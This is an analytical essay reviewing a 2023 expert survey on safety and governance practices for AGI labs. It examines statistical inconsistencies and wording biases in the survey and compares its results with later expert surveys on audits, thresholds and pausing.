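These delays show that a leading lab can slow down without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's shares even rose on the news, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). The delays are weaker evidence that a lab would pause for as long as safety required, because six weeks is short and Anthropic chose the timing and terms itself.

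In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Instead, he proposes legislation to slow the most advanced work. According to Johnson, one option is to limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research and development. Amodei prefers the other option, blocking the training and release of new models until companies have developed suitable safeguards.

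A law like this would address the objection about pausing alone, at least among the companies it covers. It would also take the decision away from the company that a pause would set back. Amodei suggests giving it to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the US government's AI testing center. That would be a large new job for a body with a small budget and no permanent leader.

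## Did people at the AI companies answer differently?

Schuett and colleagues reported, as one of their three key findings, that respondents from AGI labs rated the fifty practices higher on average than other respondents did. The mean rating was 1.54 for AGI labs, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia, and they report that the labs' mean was significantly higher than that of each of the other groups. They found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement.

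According to the paper's appendix tables, lab employees and other respondents gave almost exactly the same average rating, 1.44. This contradicts the summary on GovAI's website, where Schuett and colleagues repeat the three means and say that the experts "closest to the technology" agreed the most on average. Such a difference would be useful to know about, because a lab can hardly dismiss rules that its own staff support more than outsiders do.

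### How the authors compared the groups

For the overall comparison, the authors pooled every rating from each group and ran a Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs each rating from one group with each rating from the other. A pair counts as 1 if the first group's rating is higher, ½ if the two are equal, and 0 if it is lower. U is the total. For example, if two lab employees gave ratings of 2 and 1 and two academics gave 1 and 0, the lab rating would be higher in three of the four pairs and equal in one, so U would be 3.5 out of a possible 4. If the groups don't differ, U should be close to half of its maximum.

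The test gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups were really the same. The reported p-values are below 0.001 for labs compared with academia and for labs compared with civil society.

For individual statements, the researchers used chi-squared tests, which compare the number of people in each group who gave each answer with the number expected if sector made no difference.

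At the usual threshold of 0.05, fifty tests would produce two or three false alarms on average, even if the groups were identical. To limit false alarms, the authors used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold. With fifty tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/50, or 0.001. If it is, the next smallest has to be below 0.05/49, and so on until one fails. The three overall comparisons between sectors needed a much milder correction, starting at 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

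### The averages don't match the tables

One appendix table lists the mean rating of every statement for labs, academia and civil society. Averaging those means produces a different ranking from the one in the text.

| | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reported in the text | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Average of the 50 statement means | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| The 30 required statements only | 1.42 | 1.61 | 1.45 |
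| The 20 optional statements only | 1.43 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Average of all individual ratings | 1.44 | 1.51 | 1.38 |

The last row gives more weight to statements that more people rated. The table lists 11 academics for every statement, but the means show how many gave a rating. For example, an academic mean of 1.43 on an optional statement is 10/7, so seven academics rated it.

On average, academics agreed with the statements slightly more than people at the labs did overall, and much more with the required statements. People at the labs led only on the optional statements, which were rated by five to seven academics and a similar number of people from civil society. The labs' mean was higher than that of the other two groups combined on 16 of the 20 optional statements but on only 12 of the 30 required ones.

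There were so few academics that one person's rating can account for most of the labs' lead. Six academics rated each of three optional statements (having a chief risk officer, having a board risk committee and publishing internal risk assessments), and exactly one strongly disagreed with each. Without that rating, the academic means would rise from 0.83, 1.00 and 1.00 to 1.40, 1.60 and 1.60, nearly closing the gap with the lab means of 1.53, 1.61 and 1.65.

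The reported lab mean of 1.54 seems inconsistent with the tables. It is higher than the labs' average on either the required or the optional statements, so no weighting of the two sets can produce it. A difference in who counted as a lab employee is an unlikely explanation, because the text and the table both give 25 lab respondents.

The academic mean has slightly more room for error, because the text lists 13 academics and the table only 11. But the mean would fall to 1.16 only if the two extra people had, on average, disagreed with the list as a whole, which is very unlikely in a survey where fewer than one answer in twenty was a disagreement.

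The tables are probably right and the text is probably wrong. A second appendix table compares the labs with "everyone else", the 22 people from academia and civil society. Combining the academic and civil society means from the first table reproduces the "everyone else" column for all fifty statements, so any error would have to affect both tables in the same way.

Four of the 51 respondents are missing from both tables, presumably because they didn't name a sector or chose one with too few people. Subtracting the other 47 people's answers from the overall counts gives these four an average rating of about 1.15, lower than any of the three sectors, but four people are too few to support firm conclusions.

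### The U value is impossibly large

For labs against civil society, the paper reports U = 1,106,715, which is above the maximum possible value. U can't exceed the number of pairs that can be made by matching a rating from one group with a rating from the other. Twenty-five lab employees rating fifty statements could give at most 1,250 ratings, and 13 people from civil society could give at most 650, so there are at most 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 pairs.

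The real maximum is even lower, because people skipped statements or answered "I don't know". The lab respondents gave 1,119 ratings and the 11 civil society respondents in the table gave 446, which makes about 499,000 pairs. Comparing the labs with all 22 other people in the tables would raise the maximum only to 1,001,505. The U of 325,295 reported for labs against academia is at least possible.

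So the authors must have either run the test on groups other than the ones they describe or made a mistake in reporting it. A mistake wouldn't be surprising, since the paper has other small errors. For instance, its table of statistics for all respondents swaps the numbers of people who answered about staged deployment and about background checks.

Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy because rerunning the test requires the unpublished sector data. The copy of the paper on GovAI's website reports the same means and two U values, and contains no correction. Until Schuett and colleagues explain the discrepancy, the survey isn't reliable evidence that lab employees supported these practices more than other experts did.

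### Why pooling the ratings exaggerates significance

Even with the right numbers, a p-value below 0.001 from this test would have been weaker evidence than it seems. The Mann-Whitney test assumes that the ratings are independent, but each lab respondent gave about 45 of them. Someone who likes safety rules will tend to rate most of the list higher than a skeptic would. If a few enthusiasts happen to work at labs, the test counts each one's enthusiasm dozens of times, as if dozens of people had expressed it.

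A standard formula gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. If N ratings come in groups of m per person, and the correlation between two ratings by the same person is r, then the ratings contain about as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

People at the AI labs gave 1,119 ratings, about 45 each. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,119 ratings would be equivalent to roughly 210 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 80. The paper doesn't report the correlation, so these values are illustrations.

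It would be simpler and safer to calculate one average per person and compare the 25 lab averages with the 11 or 13 academic ones. The researchers had planned regression analyses of the effects of sector and gender, but reasonably dropped them because the sample was too small. The small sample was just as much of a problem for the pooled test, but pooling hid it by turning 25 people into more than a thousand data points.

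### Where lab employees were cooler or warmer

The differences on individual statements are more interesting than the overall averages, but they are only suggestive. These are some of the larger gaps between respondents from the labs and everyone else.

| Statement | Labs | Everyone else | Gap | Gap as a multiple of its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny by other labs | 1.22 | 0.25 | +0.97 | 2.6 |
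| Access for independent researchers | 1.38 | 0.90 | +0.47 | 1.8 |
| Register large training runs | 0.87 | 1.32 | −0.45 | 1.4 |
| Security standards | 1.27 | 1.79 | −0.52 | 1.6 |
| Enterprise risk management | 0.71 | 1.24 | −0.53 | 1.4 |
| Pause if a model is dangerous enough | 1.36 | 1.91 | −0.55 | 2.5 |
| Notify a state actor | 0.55 | 1.23 | −0.68 | 2.2 |

Three of the fifty gaps are more than twice their standard error. Chance alone would produce two or three, so the number of large gaps is no evidence that the sectors differed.

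The means and standard errors give some information about who disagreed. For example, one person strongly disagreed with red teaming. If all 25 lab employees had agreed with it, their mean of 1.76 would require 19 strong agreements and six weaker ones, and the standard error would be 0.09. The standard error in the table is 0.17, which fits only if the strong disagreement came from a lab employee.

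Third-party audits, monitoring and internal review before publication also had one opponent each, and by the same reasoning each opponent worked at a lab. The four objections may have come from different people or from the same person. Either way, the few objections to the survey's most popular practices came disproportionately from the labs.

The answers on pausing were similar. All 22 people outside the labs agreed with it (20 strongly). Of the 25 lab employees, 22 agreed (15 strongly), one was neutral and two disagreed. Those two were the only people in the survey who disagreed with pausing. The lab mean was lower because a smaller share of lab employees agreed strongly and three did not agree.

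The gap on security standards comes entirely from three lab employees who strongly disagreed with the statement. Nobody else in the survey disagreed. The other 19 lab employees who gave a rating averaged 1.79, the same as the 19 people outside the labs.

Lab employees also made up at least four of the five people who opposed notifying a government before a release. One possible explanation is self-interest, since any delay would hurt the lab. Another is that lab employees knew better how hard it would be to find an official who could use the information.

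Treating everyone outside the labs as one group also hides differences among them. On registering large training runs, civil society (1.00) was much closer to the labs (0.87) than to academia (1.64). On warning people whom a model would harm, labs and academia both averaged 0.80, while civil society averaged 1.33. Civil society was also the least supportive of labs notifying one another, with a mean of 0.

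Lab employees were more supportive of scrutiny by other labs than respondents from outside the labs were. Of the 18 lab employees who gave a rating, 17 agreed and one was neutral. Among the other respondents, six agreed, five disagreed and one was neutral. Lab employees were also more supportive of giving independent researchers access to released models. Perhaps they had more confidence in what other researchers would find, or expected to do some of the examining themselves.

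This is the most lopsided result in the table, but it is not statistically significant. Five of these 30 people disagreed, and none of the five worked at labs. If sector made no difference, about three of the five would typically work at labs, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 180, or 0.0056. That is well above the corrected threshold of 0.001. If the fifty statements were independent, the chance of finding at least one result this unlikely would be roughly one in four.

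The lack of significant results doesn't show that the sectors agreed. Schuett and colleagues warn that tests on samples this small can be "capricious" and may miss real differences. On the statement about scrutiny by other labs, the group means would have had to differ by about 1.2 points to be significant at the 0.001 threshold, and most statement means lie between 1 and 2. The survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between lab employees and outsiders on several of these practices.

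The authors found no significant difference between the 32 men and 14 women either, overall or on any single statement. They also used a clustering algorithm to look for groups of respondents with similar answers and backgrounds, but the four clusters it produced overlapped too much to be distinct groups.

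## Did the way the questions were put produce the agreement?

Respondents in every sector saw the same wording, so comparing sectors can't show whether the design pushed all the ratings up. Four features of the design might have done so. Respondents could only agree or disagree with a statement somebody else had written. The statements were mostly abstract, and many relied on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently". None mentioned a cost or a date. Respondents never had to choose one practice over another.

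### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), measured it with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. They randomly gave some people the original question and others a version with the opposite meaning. Without the bias, the share of people who agree with a claim should equal the share who reject its opposite. On 52 of the 53 questions, a larger share supported the original claim when they could do so by agreeing with it than when they had to reject its opposite.

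Most of the questions were about political rumors and facts, but one resembled the AGI survey's "should" statements. Eighty percent agreed that US presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election they narrowly lose, while only 52% disagreed that candidates need not accept it. Hill and Roberts correct for the bias by assuming that it is equally strong in both directions. If true support is *Y* and the bias is *δ*, then:

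$$Y + \delta = 80, \qquad Y - \delta = 52$$

This gives true support of 66% and a bias of 14 percentage points, which is larger than the study's average.

This correction won't work for the AGI survey, because agreeing with any of its fifty statements meant wanting labs to be more careful or more open. A few reversed statements, such as "AGI labs need not commission third-party audits", would have exposed anyone who was agreeing out of habit.

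This bias is probably smaller among experts. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* says that less educated and less informed people are more prone to it, and that it is stronger when an interviewer is present. The AGI survey's respondents were specialists filling in an online form. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation of the bias, in which people automatically accept a statement as they read it and then reconsider only if they have the ability and motivation. The experts clearly had the ability, but their motivation is less certain, since the median respondent spent only 11 minutes on the survey. *Clusters of cultures* notes that a taxing questionnaire can also bring out the bias.

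But in Hill and Roberts' US data, the bias was stronger among very conservative and very liberal people, and for news headlines that suited a person's politics. If something similar happens with AI, people who already worry about safety might approve safety measures without much thought. Nobody has tested this on AI experts.

The answers to the AGI survey suggest that acquiescence bias was modest. Thirteen people chose "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, where someone who agrees by default would have agreed. Total agreement also ranged from 42.1% to 98% across the statements, so respondents were clearly reading them. Acquiescence could still have added a few percentage points to every statement, but it can't explain why agreement varied so much between them.

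Answers to agree-or-disagree questions can also be ambiguous. Someone who disagreed that labs should "strongly consider" offering powerful models only through an API might have opposed the idea or thought that labs should do it without exception. According to *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, studies have found that scales measure opinions better when the answer options refer directly to the thing in question. For example, a survey could ask how useful audits are, with options from "not at all useful" to "extremely useful".

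### Words that are hard to oppose

Some of the statements used words that already implied approval. One was that labs should take "adequate measures" against espionage, which is hard to oppose because "adequate" means good enough. Another was that labs should pause if they find "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". If "sufficiently" means dangerous enough to justify a pause, the statement is true almost by definition. At least some respondents must have taken it as a stronger claim, because two disagreed and two were neutral.

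These qualifiers did not guarantee a high score. The word "appropriate" appears in four statements, with means of 1.80 (safety restrictions), 1.72 (reporting incidents), 1.06 (registering training runs) and 0.90 (notifying a government before a release). In the statement on safety restrictions, it describes the restrictions themselves, so someone who dislikes a particular restriction can consider it inappropriate and still agree with the statement. In the other three, it describes the government body that would receive the information, so a respondent who didn't want labs to tell any government would find it harder to agree.

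The word "powerful" may have mattered more. Fifteen of the fifty statements are about powerful models, but the survey's opening definitions covered only AGI, AGI labs, and safety and governance practices. One respondent might have pictured every successor to GPT-4, and another only a system close to AGI. Both could have strongly agreed that labs should commission an audit before each release, even though this would be a heavy burden under the first reading and rarely required under the second.

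### From general principles to specific rules

The survey provides a rough test of how much the abstract wording mattered, because some statements apply a general idea to a specific case.

| Statement | Mean | Strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|
| **Assess risks before deployment** | 1.90 | 47 of 51 |
| Repeat the assessment after significant updates | 1.14 | 23 of 51 |
| Assess risks before internal use | 0.97 | 10 of 36 |
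| **Put appropriate safety restrictions in place** | 1.80 | 42 of 51 |
| Deploy in stages | 1.33 | 25 of 51 |
| Don't open-source unless shown to be safe enough | 1.25 | 29 of 51 |
| Strongly consider offering models only through an API | 1.19 | 23 of 51 |

Support was lower for the specific measure than for the general principle in every case. Fifty of 51 people wanted labs to assess risks before deployment, but only 41 wanted them to repeat the assessment after a significant update, so at least nine supported the principle without supporting this use of it. Similarly, at least 11 people who wanted safety restrictions did not agree that labs should strongly consider API-only access.

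The specific statements also proposed different things, so wording alone may not have caused the drop. Updating a model or using it only inside the company may be less risky than releasing a new one. The statements on updates and internal use also went beyond risk assessment. They called for labs to treat updates much like new models in general, and internal use much like external releases. Pew Research Center advises against asking about two things at once because the answers are hard to interpret. Someone who wanted a new risk assessment but not the rest had no clear way to answer.

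The statement on internal use was optional, but the missing answers can't account for its low score. If all 15 people who skipped it had strongly agreed, its mean would have risen only to 1.28.

For safety restrictions, the drop is partly logical, because everyone might want some restriction while disagreeing about which one. One person might prefer staged deployment and another customer screening, and both would agree with the general statement. The 98% support for safety restrictions could therefore be sincere even if no particular restriction a lab could adopt would get that much support.

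Schuett and colleagues explain the weaker support for specific deployment strategies differently. They suspect that these statements were too general, since the right strategy may depend on the circumstances. This seems to conflict with their view that abstract wording raised agreement across the survey, but both can be true. "Deploy powerful models in stages" specifies a measure but not when it applies, so anyone who can think of an exception has a reason to hold back. "Appropriate safety restrictions" leaves both the measure and the circumstances open, so respondents can take "appropriate" to allow for any exceptions they have in mind.

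Some specific statements scored higher than a general one on the same subject. The general statement that outside scrutiny should increase with a model's capabilities had a mean of 1.58. Third-party model audits (1.80) and red teaming (1.76) scored higher, while the other four forms of scrutiny scored lower, down to 0.72 for scrutiny by other labs. Respondents evidently thought some kinds of scrutiny were more worthwhile than others. The statement on notifying other labs ranked last, even though it was abstract and had no detail to object to.

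### Named standards and "I don't know"

The statement on enterprise risk management gave NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 31000 as examples, and 25.5% of respondents answered "I don't know". The statement on security standards gave ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and 13.7% answered "I don't know". Respondents gave that answer 44 times across the 30 statements that everyone had to answer, and 20 of those were for these two statements.

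Schuett and colleagues concluded that their examples might have been too specific and that they should have described enterprise risk management more accessibly. A plainer description would probably have raised the score, but it might also have hidden the useful finding that a quarter of these experts had no opinion on a standard way for companies to manage risk. Nearly all of them strongly agreed that labs should assess risks, but many could not say whether labs should adopt an established framework for doing so.

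Some of the "I don't know" answers may also have come from people who understood the frameworks but doubted that they would fit. The risk management statement combined three proposals: that labs should adopt a framework, tailor it to AGI, and focus it mainly on the lab's impact on society. Someone who knew ISO 31000 well might still have been unsure whether it could be adapted this way. The security statement likewise said that standards "need to be tailored to an AGI context", which nobody had finished doing in 2023.

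### No price and no deadline

People can answer a question very differently when it mentions a drawback. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favored military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43% and opposition rose from 25% to 48%.

People can know about a drawback without weighing it when they answer, especially at about 13 seconds per statement. Americans in 2003 knew that soldiers die in wars, and reminding them still changed their answers. Reminding experts on AI governance that audits take time and money might have less effect, since they presumably know this, but they too may not have weighed it when they answered.

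The AGI survey did include some practices with obvious drawbacks. Pausing development delays a product, but 47 of 51 respondents supported it if the danger was sufficient. Nobody opposed having a "significant fraction" of employees work on safety rather than capabilities, although salaries are a major expense. These results suggest that respondents were willing to accept some drawbacks, but they don't show how large, since a "significant fraction", for example, could mean 5% of the staff or half of it.

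The lack of a date caused similar uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have taken "should" to mean now or within two years, and others to mean in three to five years or whenever AGI was getting close. Participants in the authors' workshop listed differing views on when AGI might arrive as an obstacle to best practices. Two people who strongly agreed that labs should have a chief risk officer might therefore have disagreed about whether any lab needed one in 2023. The statement on security allowed for delay, since labs only had to match intelligence agencies "eventually".

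### No need to choose

A respondent could strongly agree with all fifty practices, but a lab with a limited budget and staff might have to choose among them. Support for a proposal can fall sharply when people are offered an alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of US voters in which support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the poll also offered standards as an option. Only 6% wanted to allow data centers with no AI rules. The institute is an advocacy group and polled voters, not experts, but the result shows how a ban can have majority support mainly because a survey leaves out a milder option.

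Many of the practices in the AGI survey had milder alternatives. Someone who agreed that labs should hire outside auditors might have been equally happy with careful internal testing and published results. The survey presented these ideas as separate statements, so respondents did not have to choose between them.

Showing people a list also affects what they consider important. After the 2008 US election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of options, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when they answered in their own words. The AGI survey's respondents could name missing practices only after rating the list. An open question at the start would have shown which of the fifty practices came to mind without prompting.

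### How much could the agreement shrink?

For a sense of scale, the table below subtracts each effect found in these experiments from the total agreement with each of the fifty statements. It then counts how many statements would still have a majority and how many would still pass the 75% test for consensus.

| Points subtracted | Source of the figure | Majority | At least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
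| 0 | Actual results | 49 | 44 |
| 14 | Acquiescence on the elections question | 45 | 22 |
| 19 | An alternative to banning data centers | 45 | 17 |
| 25 | Casualties in Iraq | 44 | 0 |

The figures in the table don't estimate the real bias in this survey, because they come from members of the public answering questions on other subjects, and a design effect would vary between statements. Adding the three effects together would also make little sense, because it could count the same respondent more than once. But the table shows that majority support for most of the practices would survive any one of these effects, while the near-unanimity could easily disappear.

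### "A feature, not a bug"

Schuett and colleagues knew that the abstract wording had probably raised agreement, and they defended it as "a feature, not a bug". They wanted to find practices with broad support, which others could then make concrete and turn into standards or law. They thought the details were too much for a single survey.

This is a good defense of using the survey to decide what to work on, since a group that rejects the idea of outside audits has no need to discuss how long an audit should last. The vague wording also makes the low scores more informative than the high ones. A practice that can't win broad support when the wording leaves out the details people might object to is unlikely to win it once they are added. Statements like the one on notifying affected parties are an exception, because the vagueness itself may have put people off.

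The defense works less well for some of the uses the authors suggest. They write that regulators could use the findings to decide which provisions to include in a law, such as a requirement to audit powerful systems before deployment. They also use the findings to stress the importance of several risk management structures that the EU's proposed AI Act did not explicitly mention, including a customized enterprise risk management framework. Only 29 of 51 respondents agreed with that one. Legislators who wanted to require audits would also have to settle the details that the survey's statement left open.

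The Unjournal's first evaluator of the paper said it was hard to treat abstract agreement as a guide to what labs should do in practice, and asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these measures "significantly delayed product releases". The second evaluator said agreement could mean many different things, and wanted the paper to state its results with more of these caveats.

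The survey can't answer the question about delays, but that isn't evidence that support would collapse. Respondents might have been quite willing to delay products, since most supported pausing development in some circumstances, which would also delay a product. The authors' defense and the evaluator's question are compatible, because experts liked the idea of audits but were not asked what they would give up for them.

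### Asking about audits in three other ways

Fifty of 51 people agreed with the survey's statement on audits, "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." Each of the following versions of the statement would have shown something that this result does not.

The question could include a drawback: "A third-party audit would delay the release of a powerful model by three months. Should the lab commission one?" Researchers could vary the delay at random, from a week to a year, to see where support starts to fall. With only 51 respondents, it would be more efficient to ask each person for the longest delay they would accept. The answers would show whether lab employees, who would bear the delay, would accept less of it than outsiders. They would also give regulators a starting figure.

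The question about audits could be rewritten as a forced choice: "Before releasing a powerful model, should a lab pay an outside organization to audit it, or test the model with its own staff and publish the results?" This would separate people who want independent checks from those who mainly want thorough testing. It would also remove the option of simply agreeing, which is why Pew Research Center prefers a choice between alternative statements. But the alternatives are hard to pick, as Hill and Roberts warn. If the alternative to an audit were no testing at all, the result would be as lopsided as the original. Hill and Roberts also found no evidence that a multiple-choice format they tried worked better than agree-or-disagree questions.

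A survey could instead ask respondents to rank practices: "A lab can afford only some of these before its next release. Rank them: a third-party audit, a larger external red team, better protection against espionage, a bug bounty program." The answers would show priorities that the original ratings can't, but not whether the practice ranked last was still worth having. Pew Research Center advises offering no more than four or five options and notes that people filling in a survey themselves tend to pick items near the top. Ranking all fifty practices would therefore require many short lists in varying order.

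Questions like these take longer to read, and busy experts might not have finished fifty of them. But the authors could have tried one or two on the same 51 people. Suppose 25 people had seen the original statement on audits and all agreed, while 26 had seen a version with a three-month delay and only 19 agreed. If the delay made no difference, a gap that large would appear less than one time in a hundred.

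## Do later expert surveys find the same?

Nobody appears to have put the fifty statements to a second group of experts. Later surveys have covered related questions with different respondents and methods. They mostly find the same broad support for precautions, but much less agreement on how they should work.

### Would the measures reduce the risk?

The 2023 respondents rated whether labs should adopt a practice, not whether they expected it to work. Someone might support audits as an inexpensive precaution while doubting that an auditor would find much.

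*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures drawn from the research literature. It asked them directly how well each measure would work against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The experts could mark a measure as technically infeasible, and they could give their reasons.

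The experts came from AI safety and the four risk areas. This partly fixes a weakness of the 2023 sample, because a specialist in power grids or discrimination law is less likely to have come to the subject through worries about AGI.

More than 60% of the experts agreed with each of three measures in all four risk areas, and all three have close counterparts on the 2023 list.

| Measure in 2024 | Closest 2023 statement | Agreed in 2023 | Mean in 2023 |
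|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessments | Pre-deployment risk assessment | 50 of 51 | 1.90 |
| Third-party audits before deployment | Third-party model audits | 50 of 51 | 1.80 |
| Safety incident reports and security information sharing | Incident reporting | 49 of 51 | 1.72 |
| (same measure) | Industry sharing of security information | 35 of 38 | 1.49 |

The favorites were similar, although reporting and information sharing did better in 2024. This may be because incident reports help with almost any kind of harm, including discrimination, while tests for dangerous capabilities mostly concern weapons and cyberattacks. The difference between the 60% and the 2023 figures does not measure a drop in support, because the 60% is a minimum and comes from a harder question.

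Uuk and colleagues also asked the experts which combination of measures they preferred. Each of the three leading measures appeared in more than 40% of the experts' combinations. Experts choosing at random would have had to pick about 11 of the 27 measures each to reach that share. This gives some reassurance about the 2023 result, where respondents could strongly agree with everything, because audits and risk assessments stayed popular when experts had to say which measures they would combine.

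In their comments, the experts stressed outside scrutiny, testing before harm occurs, and transparency. Those principles fit the three leading measures well and give reasons to expect a measure to help, but they don't show that it has helped in practice.

The two surveys are also less independent than they look. Noemi Dreksler of GovAI is an author of both, and an appendix to the 2024 paper includes fifty items that appear to be the 2023 statements. The 2024 paper's lead author, Risto Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter calling for a pause. The shared material could easily explain why both surveys considered similar measures, but it less easily explains why people from other fields thought the same measures would work.

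### How much would precautions help overall?

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026, had far more participants but no questions about particular practices. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. They answered in three rounds from September to November 2025, and between rounds they saw the group's ratings and other experts' anonymous reasons.

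For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, and once assuming that both made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

The average probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% in the first case and 12% in the second. For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, it fell from 21% to 12%. The experts evidently expected precautions to help a good deal but still to leave a lot of risk, since all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

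These numbers are hard to connect to the 2023 list. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, such as audits by labs or export controls. The first scenario also included whatever companies were already doing in 2025, so the reduction excludes any benefit from practices they had adopted by then.

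The study cites the 2023 survey once, when suggesting a future Delphi study on how effective and practical different mitigations would be. The 2024 survey had already asked a version of that question, but in one round. Three years after the 2023 survey, nobody had asked experts to reconsider its list of practices after reading one another's objections.

### Who should take the precautions?

The 2023 survey was about companies, so its respondents had little opportunity to assign responsibility to anyone else. In the Delphi study, experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks. Members of the public affected by AI, whom the experts considered among the most vulnerable, received 2 or 3 for most.

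This supports the premise of the 2023 survey with a much larger sample and a question that offered alternatives. But the experts also gave governments, regulators and standards bodies a 4 or 5 on most risks, and one wrote that they had more responsibility than private companies. A list of practices for labs therefore covers only part of what this group wanted.

In the study, "responsibility" covered who ought to act, who is able to, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. An expert who thought companies had the necessary skills but governments should decide could still have given companies a 5. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate these meanings.

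They also used a demanding test of consensus on responsibility, which required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. In the 2023 survey, the statement on pausing would pass this test, with 38 of 51 people choosing the top answer and 47 within a point of it. The statement against unsafe open-sourcing would fail, since only 29 of 51 chose the top answer.

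Some of the same people were involved in both studies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a named respondent in 2023, is a co-author of the Delphi study, and many of its co-authors took part as experts. The Delphi study had 272 participants, so a few repeat respondents can't account for its result. A bigger concern, which the researchers also raise, is that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may worry about them more than other experts do.

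### What happens when the questions get more specific?

The 2023 statements relied heavily on phrases such as "sufficiently dangerous" and "above a certain size". *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a later survey with the same lead author, examined what such phrases should mean. A threshold here is a point, set in advance, beyond which a company has to take further precautions. The survey put 98 statements to 166 experts in September and October 2024, using the same five-point scale as in 2023.

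The sample was broader than in 2023. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to a network of experts run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The network includes people from governments, a group with no recorded respondents in 2023. The other 111 were AI researchers from outside the network. All questions were optional, and the number of people answering fell from about 160 on the first question to about 113 on the last, so the later results depend on the participants who kept answering.

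Participants generally agreed on principles. They wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, such as deciding whether a system needs more scrutiny or whether development should pause. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and they thought neither companies nor governments should set them alone.

Agreement was weaker on how to put this into practice. Participants had no shared view on how to justify a specific threshold or how many levels there should be. If a model crossed a threshold, most thought the company should disclose this publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they disagreed on what else it should do. People who agree that labs should pause over "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, as nearly all the 2023 respondents did, might therefore still disagree about which capabilities qualify, or whether to pause when a model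 crosses a particular threshold.

Respondents in 2023 favored reporting accidents much more than announcing releases. The support for disclosure fits that result, because a company that reports crossing a threshold is also reporting a danger.

Participants disagreed about thresholds based on the amount of computing power used in training. Some liked them because computing power is easy to measure and outsiders can check it. Others thought companies could game the thresholds, or that they would soon become ineffective. Participants widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. These views are compatible with the 2023 support for registering large training runs, since registration is only a way to notify a government that a run is coming.

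The participants' concerns about thresholds also bear on audits. They recognized that companies have conflicts of interest and might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold, which is a good argument for independent audits. But they also pointed to the limits of current model evaluations and the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk. An independent auditor would have to use the same poor methods as the company, so a clean report could give false comfort.

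Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds survey had a similar problem to the 2023 survey. They did not ask participants whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questions may have implied that they were. Some participants questioned the usefulness of thresholds anyway.

### A panel recruited to disagree

Finland-based researchers Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a Policy Delphi, a type of Delphi study meant to bring out disagreement and the assumptions behind it rather than build consensus. They invited 203 specialists in European AI policy in spring 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Seven of the 29 worked for the European Commission or Parliament and three for industry.

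These respondents had different concerns from the 2023 sample. Asked to choose up to three major risks that AI poses to democratic societies, 12 of 22 chose the concentration of power in AI companies and only five chose the safety and security of advanced systems.

One of their statements helps address the worry that experts agree with whatever they read. It proposed that the EU "should continue to rely on industry self-regulation", through standards, codes of practice and similar tools. Agreeing with it meant trusting companies, which was not true of the statements in the 2023 survey. Eighty percent disagreed and 10% agreed. A habit of agreeing would have pushed the answers the other way, so the rejection was real, at least in this group of about twenty people. One respondent's reason was that "competition and market dynamics make self-regulation wholly unsuitable".

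This can be reconciled with the 2023 results, because a person can want a lab to commission audits and also think it foolish to depend on the lab's goodwill. The panel also did not reject everything the statement covered, since just over half rated standard-setting with industry as somewhat or very important to keeping EU rules up to date.

The panel was split on limiting AI development. Ten of 21 respondents (48%) thought it desirable for safety concerns to lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years, five thought it undesirable, and six were neutral. The 48% support is close to the 57% in 2023 for holding back models far ahead of their rivals, and far below the 92% for pausing. However, "severely restricted" is strong wording, and the statement about pausing applied only after a lab had found a danger.

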